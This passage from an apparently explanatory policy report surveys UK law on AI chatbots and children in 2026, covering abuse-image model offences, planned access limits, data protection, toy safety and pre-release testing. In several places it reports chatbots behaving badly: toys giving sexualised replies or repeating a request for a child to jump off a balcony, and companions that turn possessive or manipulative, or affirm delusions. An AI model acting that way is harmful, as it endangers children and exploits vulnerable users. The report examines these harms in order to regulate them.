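An earlier survey, reported in 2025 in Internet Matters' *New report reveals how risky and unchecked AI chatbots are the new*, found lower use, at 64% of 1,000 UK children. Chatbot use has very likely grown since then, but the two surveys had different samples, so the difference between them is a poor measure of how much.

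These statistics also change as people repeat them. Forty MPs signed UK Parliament's *EDM (Early Day Motion) 332* (2026), a statement of opinion which claimed that over a third of children find talking to a chatbot like talking to a friend. Internet Matters had reported 35%, but only of the children who used chatbots, which would be about 22% of all the children it surveyed.

Alongside the survey, Ofcom published *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on how people in the UK use AI companions and what that could mean for online safety. Children of the Digital Age notes that the paper considers risks beyond individual harmful messages, and concludes that safety tests should cover long conversations as well as single replies. In June, Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2026) announced research on AI chatbot services themselves, in connection with Ofcom's duties under the Act. This research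 could help show what chatbots tell their users, but researchers would need to follow the same children for months or years to learn whether a companion makes a child more isolated.

### The new offences on AI image tools

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will make it illegal anywhere in the UK to adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an AI model optimised to make child sexual abuse images, according to the government's factsheet on child sexual abuse material. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

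The offence can cover a model that runs offline on someone's own computer, which section 216A largely does not. The factsheet describes offenders who train ordinary models on abuse images, or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse images, found a webpage linking to models that featured the likenesses of 128 named victims. It also identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from about 13 the year before.

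The government says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". An offender who gets a general chatbot to make an abuse image commits a crime, but the company does not commit this offence. The Act also lets ministers authorise organisations to possess the illegal models for testing, and gives Ofcom and the intelligence agencies a defence.

Possessing a "paedophile manual", meaning any item that contains advice on abusing children sexually, was already illegal. Parliament has also extended the offence to cover guides to making AI-generated abuse images. This could matter for chatbots because possession offences largely avoid arguments about what a model or its provider intended. If a chatbot wrote such a guide, the reply would probably be illegal content, and regulations under section 216A could then require the provider to prevent it.

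The separate offence on nudification tools covers making, adapting or supplying them but, unlike the offence on child abuse models, not possessing them.

It is unclear whether either offence is in force. Royal Assent does not automatically bring every part of an Act into effect, and the 11 May factsheet gives no start date for the offence on child abuse models.

### The power to restrict children's access

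The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 gave ministers a separate power, under section 214A, to restrict children's access to online services or particular features. Ministers can use it against lawful chatbot replies and habit-forming design because, unlike section 216A, it does not depend on illegal content.

More than 116,000 people responded to the consultation that preceded the government's plans. DSIT published them in June and July 2026. For chatbots, it promised to:

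- stop under-18s from using services that primarily offer sexualised content;
- stop other chatbots from offering children features that enable sexually explicit content or role-play;
- require chatbots to give all under-18s regular breaks; and
- work with regulators on harmful mental health advice, and ban children from certain chatbots if other measures are not enough.

The plans exempt chatbots typically used in business or customer service. The regulations will contain the exact definitions.

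The rules on sexual content would address the gap in the criminal law, because a provider would have to keep explicit role-play away from a 13-year-old whether or not the role-play was an offence. The provider would need reliable age checks to know which users are children.

Mandatory breaks would do less to address dependence. They limit how long a child talks without stopping, but the companion could be just as possessive after the break. A break could also interrupt a child who had just mentioned suicide, unless the regulations made an exception or required the chatbot to point to other help. A panel of experts chaired by Professor Russell Viner will advise on how long and how frequent the breaks should be.

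Withdrawing a chatbot also carries risks. *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing*, from the suicide prevention charity Samaritans, asks Ofcom to monitor dependence on chatbots and the effects on users' mental health when a company suddenly withdraws one. A ban could suddenly cut some children off in the same way. That risk is a reason to phase a ban in and offer support, but it hardly justifies leaving sexualised companions available to children.

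DSIT reports that 80% of respondents to the full version of the consultation saw particular risks where chatbots mimic friendship, as did 68% of 16- to 21-year-olds who answered the children's version. But the UK government warns in its summary of the evidence that respondents chose to take part and that poorer families were underrepresented. The percentages therefore should not be read as national opinion.

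None of these chatbot rules was in force by 6 December 2026. The first regulations, due before Parliament by the end of the year, cover the ban on social media for under-16s. DSIT promised the others within a year of its July response, so the chatbot rules might not appear until mid-2027.

The government has also changed since the consultation, and DSIT's consultation paper is now labelled as a publication of the "2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government". Lisa Nandy's department, DCMS, has continued with the plans. Its fact sheet, updated on 18 September, still said that the first regulations were due by the end of the year and that the changes would take effect in spring 2027.

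### Data protection law

Data protection law already applies to standalone chatbots, as the ICO's investigation of xAI shows. A provider that records what people in the UK type must have a lawful reason, explain what it is doing, and collect no more than it needs. It must take extra care with information about health or sex lives, which people often confide to a companion chatbot. Under the ICO's code for services that children are likely to use, companies should not use children's data in ways that harm their wellbeing.

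The law could therefore restrict some methods that create dependence. Suppose an app analysed a teenager's old conversations to predict when he was about to leave, then sent him a message about how lonely the companion would be. The ICO could ask whether that was a fair use of his data. He could also complain to the ICO or claim compensation in court. Section 216A does not mention a comparable right to compensation.

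But data protection law covers how companies use information, so it would do little about an extreme diet plan or a reply that affirmed a user's delusion.

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights, found the law on AI as a whole "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some of the harms, but nobody coordinates their work, and the committee thought this would leave some people without redress. It also objected that powerful AI developers can pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems. A small company that builds a companion app on another company's model might end up responsible for behaviour it could not fully test or change.

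### Product safety law

General product safety law also requires companies to sell only safe consumer products, and makes manufacturers liable in some cases for injuries that defective goods cause. Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly for physical goods, such as kettles, and it is doubtful whether they cover conversations with a chatbot on a website or app.

If a company puts a chatbot in a toy, toy safety rules apply, and the manufacturer must assess the toy before selling it. Mortimer (2026), in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*, reported on 6 November that a plush rabbit marketed for toddlers had given sexualised responses to questions. It was one of at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in the UK with no evidence of safety testing.

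A toy that talks through a company's online model would probably also be an AI service under section 216A. But a sexualised reply to a toddler could be lawful for the same reason as role-play with a 13-year-old, so toy safety law may be more useful. Toy testing has traditionally looked for small parts, toxic materials and faulty wiring, though, and laboratories would need a very different test for what a toy might later say.

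Medical device law covers another small group of chatbots. According to DSIT, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency can act on chatbots that claim to diagnose, treat or manage a mental health condition. It can therefore act on an app that promises to treat depression but may not be able to act on one that offers "a friend who listens", even if depressed people use both in the same way. The All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence heard that the greatest risks in mental health AI come from systems that fall just outside the agency's remit but that people use as if they were therapists. The agency is reviewing how to regulate AI in healthcare.

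### Testing chatbots before release

In November 2026 MPs and peers argued that companies should have to show that some AI products are safe before selling them. *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026) reported on 27 November that 52 of them wanted AI chatbot toys taken off sale until they were proved safe. One toy had repeated a tester's request for a child to jump off a balcony. The toy did not come up with the request itself, but a toddler might not notice the difference, and the manufacturer could have found the problem in an afternoon of testing.

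A cross-party committee of MPs had made a broader case nine days earlier in *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), which lists ten gaps in the UK's rules on AI safety, including the absence of safety evidence before release. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but it is not a regulator. Companies do not have to give it access before a launch, or delay the launch if it disagrees with their own assessment. The MPs thought government should have the final say on such decisions, and that people would not adopt AI widely unless they trusted it.

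The committee focused on the most capable general models, and the campaign over toys focused on physical products. Much of their reasoning also applies to companion apps, though neither set out a plan for them. A company cannot recall a harmful conversation as it would a faulty product, and the first people to discover a fault may be the ones it hurts. Outside testing can find problems that a company has missed or chosen to accept. Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reported in October that Common Sense Media had found failures in five key areas of a chatbot designed for teenagers and already available to them.

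Industry generally wants rules to be proportionate. In May, *Children Online* (2026), from the technology trade association techUK, called for risk-based measures grounded in evidence. It was responding to the children's consultation, not to a proposal for testing. It also pointed out that Britain already had one of the world's most comprehensive systems for protecting children online, but that point is weaker for standalone chatbots, which the system largely left out. Proportion still matters, because a furniture shop's delivery bot does not need the same examination as a companion for lonely teenagers.

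The rule also faces practical objections. Testers would need to decide what "safe" means, since no language model will behave well in every conversation. A two-week test could easily miss a companion chatbot that becomes manipulative after six months. Providers often change their models and instructions, and requiring approval for every change would delay safety fixes as well as other updates. Large companies could afford to comply more easily than small ones, and a certificate might give parents too much confidence.

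These objections are strongest against a licence for every chatbot. They are much weaker against mandatory tests for toys and companions that companies market to children, repeated after major changes and followed by checks once the product is on sale. It would be enough for the tests to look for failures that any careful company should find, such as sexual replies to a child or enthusiastic agreement with an obvious delusion.

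Ministers could not use section 216A to require tests of whether a companion chatbot makes adults dependent or reinforces their delusions, so that would need another law.
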